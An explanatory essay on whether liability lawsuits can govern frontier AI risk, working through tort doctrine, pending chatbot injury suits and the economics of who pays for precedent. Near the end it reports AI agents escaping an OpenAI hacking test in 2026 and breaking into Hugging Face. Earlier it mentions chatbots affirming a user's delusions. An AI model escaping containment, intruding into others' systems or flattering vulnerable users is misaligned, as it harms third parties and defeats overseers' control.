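# Can Liability Lawsuits Govern AI Risk When Nobody Wants to Pay for the Precedent?

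## How is a lawsuit supposed to make an AI developer more careful?

Tort law lets a court order a person or company to pay for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. It deals with car crashes, medical mistakes and faulty appliances and, since the mid-2020s, with injuries and deaths that families blame on AI chatbots. In the United States, judges make most tort law while deciding cases, so it applies to a new technology before any legislature has acted. It already applies to frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

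In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a supporting role. They preferred regulation if forced to choose, but thought lawsuits could fill the gap until it arrived. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Ramakrishnan still called the advance regulation of frontier AI models "anemic" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and expected tort law to do most of the governing for now.

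### The arithmetic of deterrence

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic case for liability. Suppose a developer can install a safeguard for $2 million a year. Without it, the developer's model has a one-in-ten chance each year of doing $50 million of harm to other people, an average of $5 million a year. With it, the chance falls to one in a hundred and the average to $0.5 million. The safeguard prevents an average of $4.5 million of harm a year for $2 million, so it is worth having.

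If a developer never pays for the harm, it saves $2 million by leaving the safeguard out. If it expects to pay in full, its average cost is $5 million without the safeguard and $2.5 million with it ($2 million for the safeguard and $0.5 million for the remaining harm), so it buys the safeguard. This incentive works without any official knowing that the safeguard exists or ordering anyone to install it.

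Now suppose the law is unclear, and the developer's lawyers think there is a one-in-four chance that a court would make it pay. The average bill is then $1.25 million without the safeguard and about $2.1 million with it, so the developer doesn't buy the safeguard. It would do so only if it thought the chance of paying was above roughly 44 percent. A court decision that developers must pay for this kind of harm raises the estimated chance of paying for every developer, including those that nobody has sued, and a decision the other way lowers it.

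The real calculation is more complicated. Legal fees and bad publicity hurt a company even when it wins, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of long litigation alone can change how companies behave. The calculation also depends on whether the victim notices the harm, sues, and finds a defendant with enough money to pay.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is a kind for which a court can award money.

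Courts often judge breach by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. The developer in the example fails this test if it leaves out the safeguard, since $2 million is less than $4.5 million. Jurors rarely get such precise figures. Breaking a safety statute or falling short of the industry's own standards counts heavily against a defendant, but obeying the regulations usually does not clear it.

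Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but not a breach. In the example, a developer that has bought the safeguard pays for the remaining $0.5 million of harm under strict liability and nothing under negligence, though buying the safeguard is its best choice under either rule. Courts impose strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they seldom add to it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI under current law if they see it as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Scholars disagree about whether courts should add it.

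Product liability law makes sellers pay for harm from defective products. It mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, and the mix varies by state, though people often describe it simply as strict. The two kinds of defect that matter most for AI are design defects and failures to warn. A design defect is a danger built into every copy. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) explains that California courts test for one by asking whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, or whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, given the safer designs available. A seller fails to warn when it gives no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about.

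| Claim | What the plaintiff must show, besides causation and damage | A possible case against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, and a failure to take reasonable care | The company releases a model without checking whether it will help criminals write a computer worm |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity | A model under test escapes and damages computers worldwide, despite every reasonable precaution |
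| Product liability: design defect | A product whose design is unreasonably dangerous | A chatbot tuned to agree with its users confirms a sick man's delusions |
| Product liability: failure to warn | A product sold without adequate warning of a known or knowable danger | The company markets a chatbot to teenagers and does not tell parents of a known risk of self-harm |

Plaintiffs usually plead several of these claims at once because each covers different conduct. Product liability requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that it will not help the victims if a model escapes from a laboratory before release or thieves steal it, but that negligence may. Many open-source releases fall outside product law for the same reason. This limit matters because some of the largest risks arise before a company has sold anything.

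### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff says happened and the resulting legal claims. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, they claimed strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a breach of California's unfair competition law. A state can send similar complaints to one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of February 3, did this for suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over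 Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The defendant's usual first move is a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. Questions such as whether a chatbot is a product often first come up at this stage. But a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss without learning anything about liability. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI, according to the case page of Hagens Berman, a plaintiffs' law firm. He ruled only on OpenAI's request that he stand aside because of an overlapping case in state court.

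Discovery comes next, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases will ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, its records of attempts to make the model misbehave, and its product planning messages. This stage is slow and expensive. Afterwards, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

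If the case goes to trial, the jury decides the disputed facts, including whether the defendant took reasonable care. The loser can then appeal. Appeal judges look for mistakes of law by the trial judge and do not hear the witnesses again. Getting from complaint to final judgment often takes several years, sometimes decades. The parties can settle at any point, and the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment.

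### Which results bind anyone else

A precedent is a court decision that later courts must follow (binding precedent) or may be guided by (persuasive precedent). Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, and generally only from the opinions they choose to publish. For example, a published opinion of the California Court of Appeal binds every trial court in the state, and decisions of the state's supreme court bind all the lower courts. A settlement binds only those who sign it, and a jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case. A trial judge's order may persuade other judges, but they are free to ignore it.

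The social media cases, a few years ahead of the AI ones, show how much this matters. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California trial judge dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that social media platforms are services, but let the negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The verdict is a significant precedent, as SCOCAblog calls it, only in the loose sense that it encourages other plaintiffs and frightens other defendants. California trial judges don't have to follow one another's rulings, and in *Neville v. Snap* another one refused to dismiss the same kinds of product claims against Snapchat, calling the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy".

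Even an appeal may leave the main question open. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let about 2,400 social media addiction suits proceed. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court did not rule on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. An appeal can also produce a rule the plaintiffs did not want. In November a California appeals court upheld a ruling that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, 2026).

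Product liability grew this way. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. He wrote only for himself, so his opinion was not binding. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, he wrote the same rule into a majority opinion, which every California court then had to apply. Courts in other states were free to reject it, but most eventually adopted some version.

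That last step is unavoidable because tort law is state law, so a win in California does not settle the law in Texas. A federal court that hears a tort case normally applies a state's law. If that state's courts have not ruled on the question, the federal court has to predict how they would rule, and its prediction does not bind them. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to diverge over AI as they have over whether gun makers must pay for mass shootings.

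### What the courts have not yet answered

The question in most pending cases is whether an AI model is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved the matter. The best-known ruling for plaintiffs is a Florida federal trial judge's 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* (2025) quotes the order as saying that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that holding. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. In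 October it asked another Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026).

Even if a court ruled that models are products, it would be hard to identify the defective part or describe the safer design the company should have used, because engineers often cannot trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming.

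It is also unclear to whom a developer owes a duty. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families of people hurt and killed in a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI because it had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the authorities. The victims had not used the product themselves. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's crime was unforeseeable, but what counts as foreseeable is open to interpretation. The type of injury also matters, because negligence law protects people against physical harm far more readily than against lost money or distress. Ramakrishnan thinks a customer defrauded by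 a carelessly built sales agent may have no negligence claim.

A jury also has little to judge reasonable care against, because industry norms on testing, release and monitoring are still forming. A plaintiff may struggle to show what the company did wrong internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts could sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan wants judges to let a jury do the same when a chatbot urges a child to kill himself. He expects most such plaintiffs could find evidence of carelessness anyway, but the cost of finding it lowers what they can get in a settlement and may stop some from suing.

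Blame may be hard to divide. One company trains a model, another hosts it, a third adapts it into an agent, and a customer gives the agent a task. If the agent then breaks into somebody's computer, no settled rule determines each party's share of the blame. The victim of a bank theft may never learn that AI was involved. Defendants can also raise federal defences against many of these claims, either under Section 230 or by arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. According to National Law Review, the Section 230 defence is unlikely to succeed. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

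Judges can answer these questions only when somebody brings a case. To get an answer that binds other courts, a plaintiff has to turn down settlement offers, risk losing on appeal, and pay lawyers and expert witnesses for years or find someone else who will. Later victims can use the ruling without paying for it, so each victim has a reason to wait for someone else to sue first.

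## Why does nobody want to pay for a precedent?

A precedent is what economists call a public good. People can use it without paying for it, and one person's use leaves just as much for the next. Public goods tend to be scarce because everyone would rather someone else paid, which is the free-rider problem. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, applied this idea to courts. A court settles a dispute between two parties, and when it explains its decision, it also makes a rule for other people. The parties pay their lawyers for both, but the rule is worth nothing to them if neither expects to be in a similar dispute again.

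A precedent may be worth a great deal to people outside the case, and for a long time. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, described the body of precedents as a stock of capital that supplies information about what the law allows. It loses value as circumstances change, and new decisions have to replace what is lost. From the citations in federal appeals decisions, they estimated that the stock loses 4 to 5 percent of its value a year, so an average ruling keeps more than half of its value after ten years. They expected narrow rulings to lose value faster than broad ones. A ruling about one chatbot's settings would presumably lose value faster than a ruling that AI models are products.

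A litigant who pays for a ruling earns nothing when later courts rely on it, unlike a songwriter, who earns a royalty each time a radio station plays her song. Landes and Posner considered royalties for precedents, but saw that they would be hard to collect because lawyers can use a decision without citing it, especially in settlement talks.

### One test case in numbers

Suppose a woman has a $1 million claim against an AI developer for a kind of harm that no appeals court has ruled on. A test case, meaning a lawsuit run mainly to obtain a precedent, would cost her side $4 million including appeals, and she has a 40 percent chance of winning. A thousand other people have similar claims or will have them later. If she wins, each of them can expect to recover $50,000 more than before, because the developer can no longer argue that it owes them nothing under the law. Assume for now that a loss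 wouldn't change what the others can expect to recover.

Suing would cost her $4 million, and a 40 percent chance of winning $1 million is worth only $400,000 to her, so she doesn't sue. A win would be worth $50 million in total to the thousand others, or $20 million on average at the same odds. Nobody brings the case, even though its expected value to them is five times what it would cost.

They could share the cost. If each paid $3,600, they would cover her expected shortfall of $3.6 million, and each would get $20,000 on average. But a claimant who keeps the $3,600 still gets the $20,000 if the others pay. Many of the thousand also don't yet know that they will have a claim, so nobody can ask them for money.

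A law firm can spread the cost of a test case, which no single client would pay, across many clients. Injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a contingency fee, a share of any money the client recovers. With a one-third fee, the firm expects about $133,000 from the test case. It expects about $6,700 from each later client, based on a 40 percent chance of collecting $16,700, a third of the extra $50,000. To get its $4 million back, the firm has to sign up about 580 of the thousand, not counting the cost of working on their cases. Rival firms that spent nothing on the test case can advertise for the same people and charge them less.

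The sums so far show only that the claimants as a group would want the case. The developer pays the $20 million, so it is not a gain to society as a whole. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit in a Costly Legal System* (Shavell, 1982) points out that a plaintiff ignores the defendant's legal bill, which tends to produce too many lawsuits. She also ignores how her suit affects the care other potential defendants take, and that effect may be worth more or less than her own gain. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) finds the same gap between private and social incentives in decisions about whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial.

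Suppose a win would persuade four developers to install the safeguard from the previous section, which has a net benefit of $2.5 million a year for each developer that installs it. Society would then gain $10 million a year from a win, or $4 million a year on average at the 40 percent odds. If the defendant also spends $4 million on lawyers, the test case repays its total cost in two years. But if all four developers already had the safeguard, the ruling would still transfer the $50 million but prevent no additional harm. The theory therefore implies that plaintiffs undervalue lawsuits whose main benefit is a useful rule, not that there are too few lawsuits in general.

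### The defendant's offer

Now suppose a foundation agrees to pay the $4 million, so the woman can credibly threaten to take the case to judgment. The developer expects a trial to cost it $400,000 on her claim, $20 million from the precedent and $4 million in legal fees, so it would pay up to $24.4 million to avoid a judgment. She expects to get $400,000 from a trial. Any settlement between those two amounts would leave both of them better off.

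The developer might offer her $5 million, five times what she could win in court, with no risk and no wait. If she takes it, the thousand others get nothing and the foundation has helped to pay for a private settlement. So funding a case is not enough to produce a precedent, because the plaintiff must also refuse the money. The choice is hers under American legal ethics, so a lawyer who wants the precedent cannot turn down the offer for her.

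In Landes and Posner's model, a case goes to trial only if the plaintiff expects to gain more than the defendant expects to lose. When both sides agree on the plaintiff's odds of winning and neither cares about the precedent, they settle to save legal fees. When only the defendant cares about the precedent and fears losing, it has a further reason to settle, and the range of settlement amounts both sides would accept becomes much wider.

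The developer can't keep buying off plaintiffs indefinitely. A second funded plaintiff can ask for the same $5 million, and by the fifth the developer has paid $25 million, more than the trial would have cost it on average. If it expects more funded plaintiffs to follow, it may fight the first case or offer much less, so buying them off works best when funded test cases are rare.

### What a loss changes

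A defeat on appeal can also set a precedent, so later claimants have something to lose. The table keeps the chance of winning at 40 percent and varies only the damage a loss would do.

| Effect of a loss on each later claimant's expected recovery | Average effect of the case on all 1,000 later claimants | Average effect of a trial on the developer, including its legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gain of $20 million | Loss of $24.4 million |
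| Falls by $10,000 | Gain of $14 million | Loss of $18.4 million |
| Falls by $50,000 | Loss of $10 million | Gain of $5.6 million |

The row that applies depends partly on what the claimants could expect before the test case. If uncertainty about the law was worth only $10,000 to each of them in settlement talks, a loss can take away at most that $10,000. Claimants who already get good settlements therefore risk losing more in a test case than claimants who get nothing.

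The last row, in which a loss does as much harm as a win does good, matches Landes and Posner's own assumption. They had one decision shift the balance of precedents slightly, by about the same amount in either direction. In their model a trial pays the two parties jointly only if

(2p − 1) × (ΔSa + ΔSb) > ra + rb

Here p is the plaintiff's chance of winning, and ra and rb are the two sides' legal costs. ΔSa and ΔSb are what the plaintiff and defendant would each save in future disputes if the precedents moved in the plaintiff's favor. In the example, ΔSa is zero because she will never sue again, and ΔSb is −$50 million. The left side is −0.2 times −$50 million, or $10 million, and legal costs are $8 million. A trial therefore leaves the parties $2 million better off together. But the developer gains $5.6 million and the plaintiff loses $3.6 million, so she drops the case if she has to pay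 her own costs. If a foundation pays them, the trial goes ahead, with a 60 percent chance of a ruling that takes $50 million from the people the foundation meant to help.

If her chance of winning rises to 60 percent, the developer wants to settle instead, because a trial would now cost it $14.6 million on average. If it faces two plaintiffs, one with a 60 percent chance and one with a 40 percent chance, it pays the first and fights the second, so the only precedent comes from the weaker case. This is a serious problem for anyone who funds test cases, because the developer is most willing to let a case reach judgment when later victims would be better off without a judgment.

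Losing a lawsuit can also help change the law. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, a survey of this literature by Depoorter and Rubin, describes Depoorter's 2011 argument that some plaintiffs sue expecting to lose, because a sympathetic loser may attract press attention and push a legislature to act. If a loss in the last row of the table had a one-in-five chance of leading to a statute as good for the claimants as a win, their average result would go from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $2 million. But this requires a plaintiff whom the public pities and legislators who are willing to act, and a funder can't count on either.

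### Repeat players

The imbalance between the woman and the developer is familiar in the study of courts. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "one-shotters", who seldom go to court, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. He treated them as two ends of a scale, with an injured driver near one end and the driver's opponent, an insurance company, near the other. A typical repeat player is large, has little at stake in any one case, and can plan for future ones. It has specialist lawyers and a reputation for toughness to protect. It can also accept a worse result in one case in return for a better rule, whereas a one-shotter has good reason to give up the chance of a better rule for cash. Galanter therefore expected precedents to tend to favour repeat players.

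One of his examples comes from Macaulay's study of disputes between car manufacturers and their dealers. The manufacturers wanted courts to interpret the Good Faith Act in a way that would guide their field staff. A case might decide a cancelled dealer's livelihood but rarely exposed the manufacturer to serious liability, so the manufacturer could keep fighting until it got an interpretation it liked. The dealer's lawyer might be working for a contingency fee.

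Galanter also cites figures on the US government, an extreme repeat player. The Solicitor General, who runs the government's cases in the Supreme Court, approved appeals of only a tenth of the defeats it could have taken there, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, compared with about two thirds for appellants in general, so being selective did not obviously help. When the other side appealed, the government won 56 percent of cases in the mid-1960s, much better than average. The office's expertise and good standing with the judges may explain that just as well as any strategy for shaping the rules.

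The evidence for the theory is thinner than its fame suggests. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's article, concluded that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation. Galanter noted that few lawsuits involve any dispute about what the rule is, and that big organisations don't always follow their own long-run interest. An insurer's employee, for example, may take a large claim to trial because settling it would be bad for his career. A one-shotter also has an advantage, because she can litigate as aggressively as she likes without worrying about facing the same opponent again. A company that hopes to settle has reason to fear, for example, a grieving parent who doesn't care about money.

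A plaintiff with only one case can sometimes get support from a repeat player, who has a reason to care about future cases. Landes and Posner mention public-interest law firms and associations such as the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. These groups expect to litigate again and can take part in a case whose named plaintiff doesn't expect to. Landes and Posner also mention the friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from someone outside the case. A brief costs far less than a lawsuit, but its author can't stop the parties from settling.

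### Do bad rules attract their own challengers?

Precedents exist, so somebody must be paying for them. Landes and Posner argued in 1976 that people go to court when the law is unclear, because the two sides disagree about who would win and can't agree on a settlement. Their lawsuit clarifies the law as a by-product. Litigation then declines until circumstances change and make the law unclear again. Landes and Posner thought this was how English and American law could rely for almost a thousand years on litigants whom nobody paid to create precedents.

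That explanation requires large claims, because even a plaintiff who is certain to win won't spend $4 million to collect $1 million. Suppose instead that the woman's claim is for $20 million, and that she puts her chances at 70 percent while the developer puts them at 20 percent. After her own costs, she expects $10 million from a trial. The developer expects to lose $8 million, including its costs, so it will offer no more than that and the case goes to court. Now suppose that losing would also set a precedent that costs the developer $50 million. This adds $10 million to its expected loss, so it will offer up to $18 million and the parties settle. Uncertainty is therefore a good source of precedents when claims are large and the defendant either isn't worried about the next case or is confident enough to want a ruling.

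Paul Rubin, who co-wrote the later survey, went further in 1977 and argued that litigation tends to weed out inefficient rules, those that cost one side more than they save the other, even if judges don't understand how this happens. For example, two companies might often be in dispute, and an inefficient rule might cost the first $10 million in the future and save the second $6 million. The first would gain $10 million from getting rid of the rule, while the second would pay at most $6 million to keep the question out of court, so the first challenges the rule. Nobody has the same incentive to challenge an efficient rule, since replacing it would cost the losers more than the winners would gain.

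Rubin's result requires both sides to have a large and roughly equal interest in future cases. Two AI companies with a long-running dispute might meet that condition, but a developer and a one-time victim do not. Together, a thousand people may lose more from the bad rule than the developer saves, but only one of them is negotiating, and her own share of the loss is small. Landes and Posner add that if neither side has a stake in future cases, neither has any reason to pay for a precedent, so Rubin's argument fails entirely.

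Landes and Posner also doubted the mechanism even where the stakes are equal. Rubin assumed that one good decision could overturn a bad rule, but they thought a single opinion was unlikely to override a hundred earlier ones. In their model, when precedent changes gradually, the parties litigate mostly where it already favours the efficient result, and people go on obeying bad rules without going to court. Landes and Posner called that result surprising and suspected that it came from their assumption that the two sides always agree on the odds of winning. Old precedents are harder to interpret, so where there has been little litigation, people should eventually disagree about the law and sue.

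George Priest's model, also from 1977, does not require litigants to have a stake in future cases. A bad rule leads to costlier accidents, so more money is at stake in each dispute and more disputes reach court. Even if judges ignore efficiency, the bad rule comes up for review more often and a good one eventually replaces it. Landes and Posner objected that judges follow precedent, so most of the extra cases will follow the bad rule and each will add another decision in its favour.

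Priest's mechanism may also fail when the bad rule is that developers owe nothing. Such a rule may produce more victims, but each has a smaller chance of collecting, so the number of lawsuits worth bringing may not rise. His model works only if some claims are large enough to bring despite an unfavourable rule and judges sometimes abandon that rule. Depoorter and Rubin report that in later, more complicated models, efficient and inefficient decisions can coexist, and the law is not guaranteed to improve.

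### Can there be too many precedents?

Some critics think the bias runs the other way. Depoorter and Rubin describe a 1994 argument by Rubin and Bailey that tort lawyers are a successful interest group. They gain from every expansion of liability, and their trade association pools information that helps them win. In this account, defendants care only about the case at hand and find it hard to organise, partly because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Defendants' lawyers also earn more when tort law grows. In a related model by Fon and Parisi (2003), plaintiffs file borderline cases with friendly judges, who therefore get more chances to make law than sceptical ones.

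A class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint, can change a law firm's incentives. If one suit covered all the claimants in the example, $51 million would be at stake and the firm's one-third fee would be $17 million. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the firm would earn $6.8 million on average, which is more than the $4 million cost, so the free-rider problem disappears. The firm would sue if its chance of winning were above about 24 percent. It would ignore the developer's legal bill, as Shavell's argument predicts, and it may also ignore the harm that a loss would do to people injured later.

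But the firm also earns its fee on a settlement. If the developer offers $15 million at the start, the firm collects $5 million without paying for a trial. A judgment would bring it only $2.8 million on average after costs. Class lawyers may therefore bring too many lawsuits and still produce few precedents. To overproduce precedents, they would need to control most of the claims, prefer rulings to settlements, and face defendants who don't think ahead. The few frontier AI developers each expect more suits of the same kind, so they look more like Galanter's repeat players than Rubin and Bailey's disorganised defendants.

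Another question is who chooses the cases. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) models an "impact litigator", a lawyer who cares only about the resulting rule. In the simpler version of the model, possible rules lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the best one is at the midpoint. Cases arrive at random, and the court sets the rule wherever the facts of the case fall on the line. Without an impact litigator, the rule ends up a quarter of the line away from the best one on average. An impact litigator looks at the cases one by one and can turn down a fixed number. Once she has used up her rejections, the court decides whichever case comes next.

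If she can turn down one case, the law improves on average even when her own views are far from the midpoint, because she rejects cases that would have put the rule at the opposite extreme. If her ideal rule is at the very end of the line, the refusal makes no difference on average. As she gains more refusals, she also starts to reject cases that would have made good law. With unlimited refusals, she can wait for a case that puts the rule exactly where she wants it. If that is more than a quarter of the line from the midpoint, the law ends up worse than a randomly chosen case would make it on average.

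The model leaves out legal costs and settlements, and it assumes that the court will always decide some case. In the test-case example, the court may not rule at all without the carefully chosen case, which makes the impact litigator more useful than Shahshahani's calculations suggest. Defendants can also keep cases from the court by settling them. A developer with enough money can do this repeatedly, so the warning about extreme preferences and great power to select cases applies to it at least as well as to a public-interest lawyer.

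A ruling can be a poor guide even if nobody chose the case strategically. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argued that the disputes which reach court are often unusual. Judges know one set of facts in detail, have no good way to survey others, and tend to assume that future cases will resemble the one in front of them. A rule drawn from one extraordinary conversation with a chatbot may fit later ones badly, so later claimants may not each get the $50,000 benefit. Schauer and Zeckhauser found the same weakness in legislation and regulation, which striking incidents also shape, so their argument does not show that waiting for a statute is better. It does support bringing several test cases with different facts, which costs more than bringing one.

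### Settlements deter too

A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take care, whether it pays through a judgment or a private settlement. If victims could count on settlements worth more than about 44 percent of the harm, the developer in the previous section would buy its safeguard even without a precedent.

Settlements can work somewhat like precedents. Galanter had heard that this happened in car accident cases, where claimants' lawyers told each other what insurers had paid. A lawyer who knows the going rate for a broken leg can ask for it without a new ruling on drivers' duties. This depends on a steady flow of similar injuries, lawyers who exchange figures, and law clear enough to make the threat of a trial believable.

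The woman with the $1 million claim has none of these advantages. Until somebody offers to pay her $4 million bill, the developer knows she won't go to court, so it can offer her almost nothing. If a funder does appear and she settles for $5 million, the developer is paying to prevent a precedent, so the amount is a poor guide to what the next victim could get. Landes and Posner left settlements out of their measure of legal capital because even a published settlement reveals little about what the law requires. If the terms are confidential, the next victim's lawyer doesn't know what to ask for, and other developers don't learn what the same harm would cost them.

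## Why did Hugging Face not sue OpenAI, and can anyone else?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a large group of its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models and datasets. The agents reached confidential data and parts of the company's working systems. On July 21, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

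Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI, although it looks like a much stronger plaintiff than the woman in the test-case example. It knew who had harmed it, and OpenAI had admitted the central fact. It could probably have paid a $4 million legal bill, since the chip maker Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.93 billion (Jensen Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). California's anti-hacking statute lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder for compensation, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed, and the court can also award the owner's legal fees.

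### What its chief executive asked for instead

In late July, Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue publicly asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build defences against such attacks. He wanted the records released so that "the entire research community can study what happened", according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He called the intrusion the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and thought it deserved an unprecedented response. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes him as treating the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than as one company's failure.

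When CNN asked whether OpenAI had responded to the request for computing power, Delangue said that the two companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner before the intrusion (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). That suggests Hugging Face preferred to talk, but companies often negotiate while a lawsuit is pending, and the threat of one tends to improve the offer. Without that threat, OpenAI had little reason to agree. The Next Web points out that the records would show competitors how OpenAI's models behave with their safeguards down, and that paying would set a price for a kind of accident likely to happen again. At that point, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request. On August 26 it published a technical report on the incident, and the research nonprofit METR published an independent one, which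 partly met the request for records.

A lawsuit might not have got Delangue what he wanted either. OpenAI would have had to hand over records in discovery, but judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, so Hugging Face's lawyers might have read records that outside researchers could not see. A court would also have based compensation on proven losses, such as the cost of the investigation, which were probably far below $100 million.

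His description of the incident suits a public campaign better than a trial. Some security researchers blame human error, because OpenAI apparently failed to isolate the test environment properly. The Next Web argues that if an engineer made a mistake, OpenAI owes an apology, not a fund for the whole field. In a negligence case, such a mistake would help the plaintiff, because a badly configured test is ordinary carelessness that a jury can understand. Hugging Face would still have faced courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, which is one reason the anti-hacking statute would have been useful to it.

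### What other people infer

Novak thought Delangue was hinting that his company was too small to fight the frontier developers in court. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation given the price Nvidia agreed to pay, though years of litigation would distract Hugging Face's managers more than OpenAI's. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group that did sue, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, but he did not explain them in the remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

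We can guess at some of the reasons. Stewart Macaulay found in 1963 that businesses with a continuing relationship seldom sue each other, and Hugging Face needs developers to keep publishing models on its site. The company is presumably also ambivalent about the precedent, because a broad ruling on who is liable for an AI system's actions might one day help somebody sue Hugging Face. Huang counts more than 3 million models on the platform, nearly all made by other people. Discovery would also have exposed Hugging Face's own security practices, and the complaint that Whitmer's group later filed alleges that the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials.

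Delangue could also use the incident without suing over it. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports that he cited it before the UN Security Council in September while arguing for open AI models. The Nvidia deal came about five weeks after he made his requests, so it can explain his original choice only if talks had already begun. It might help explain why Hugging Face has not sued since, because a company that is being sold has reason to avoid an open-ended lawsuit, and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. These motives are conjecture, and Delangue may simply have meant what he said.

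If the guesses are roughly right, Hugging Face could afford a test case but would gain little from the result, because most of the benefit would go to other companies that AI agents break into later. Hugging Face can still sue until at least July 2029, because the anti-hacking statute allows three years.

Other victims could also have sued. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. Other developers have reported incidents too. CNBC described the suit by Whitmer's group as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. If that is right, no company or agency whose systems AI agents entered during the 2026 tests had publicly sued by the end of September.

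### How LASST got into court

Whitmer's group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, together with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. LASST describes itself as a nonprofit that works to make advances in science and technology safer, and it has also filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the Ninth Circuit defending state AI transparency laws.

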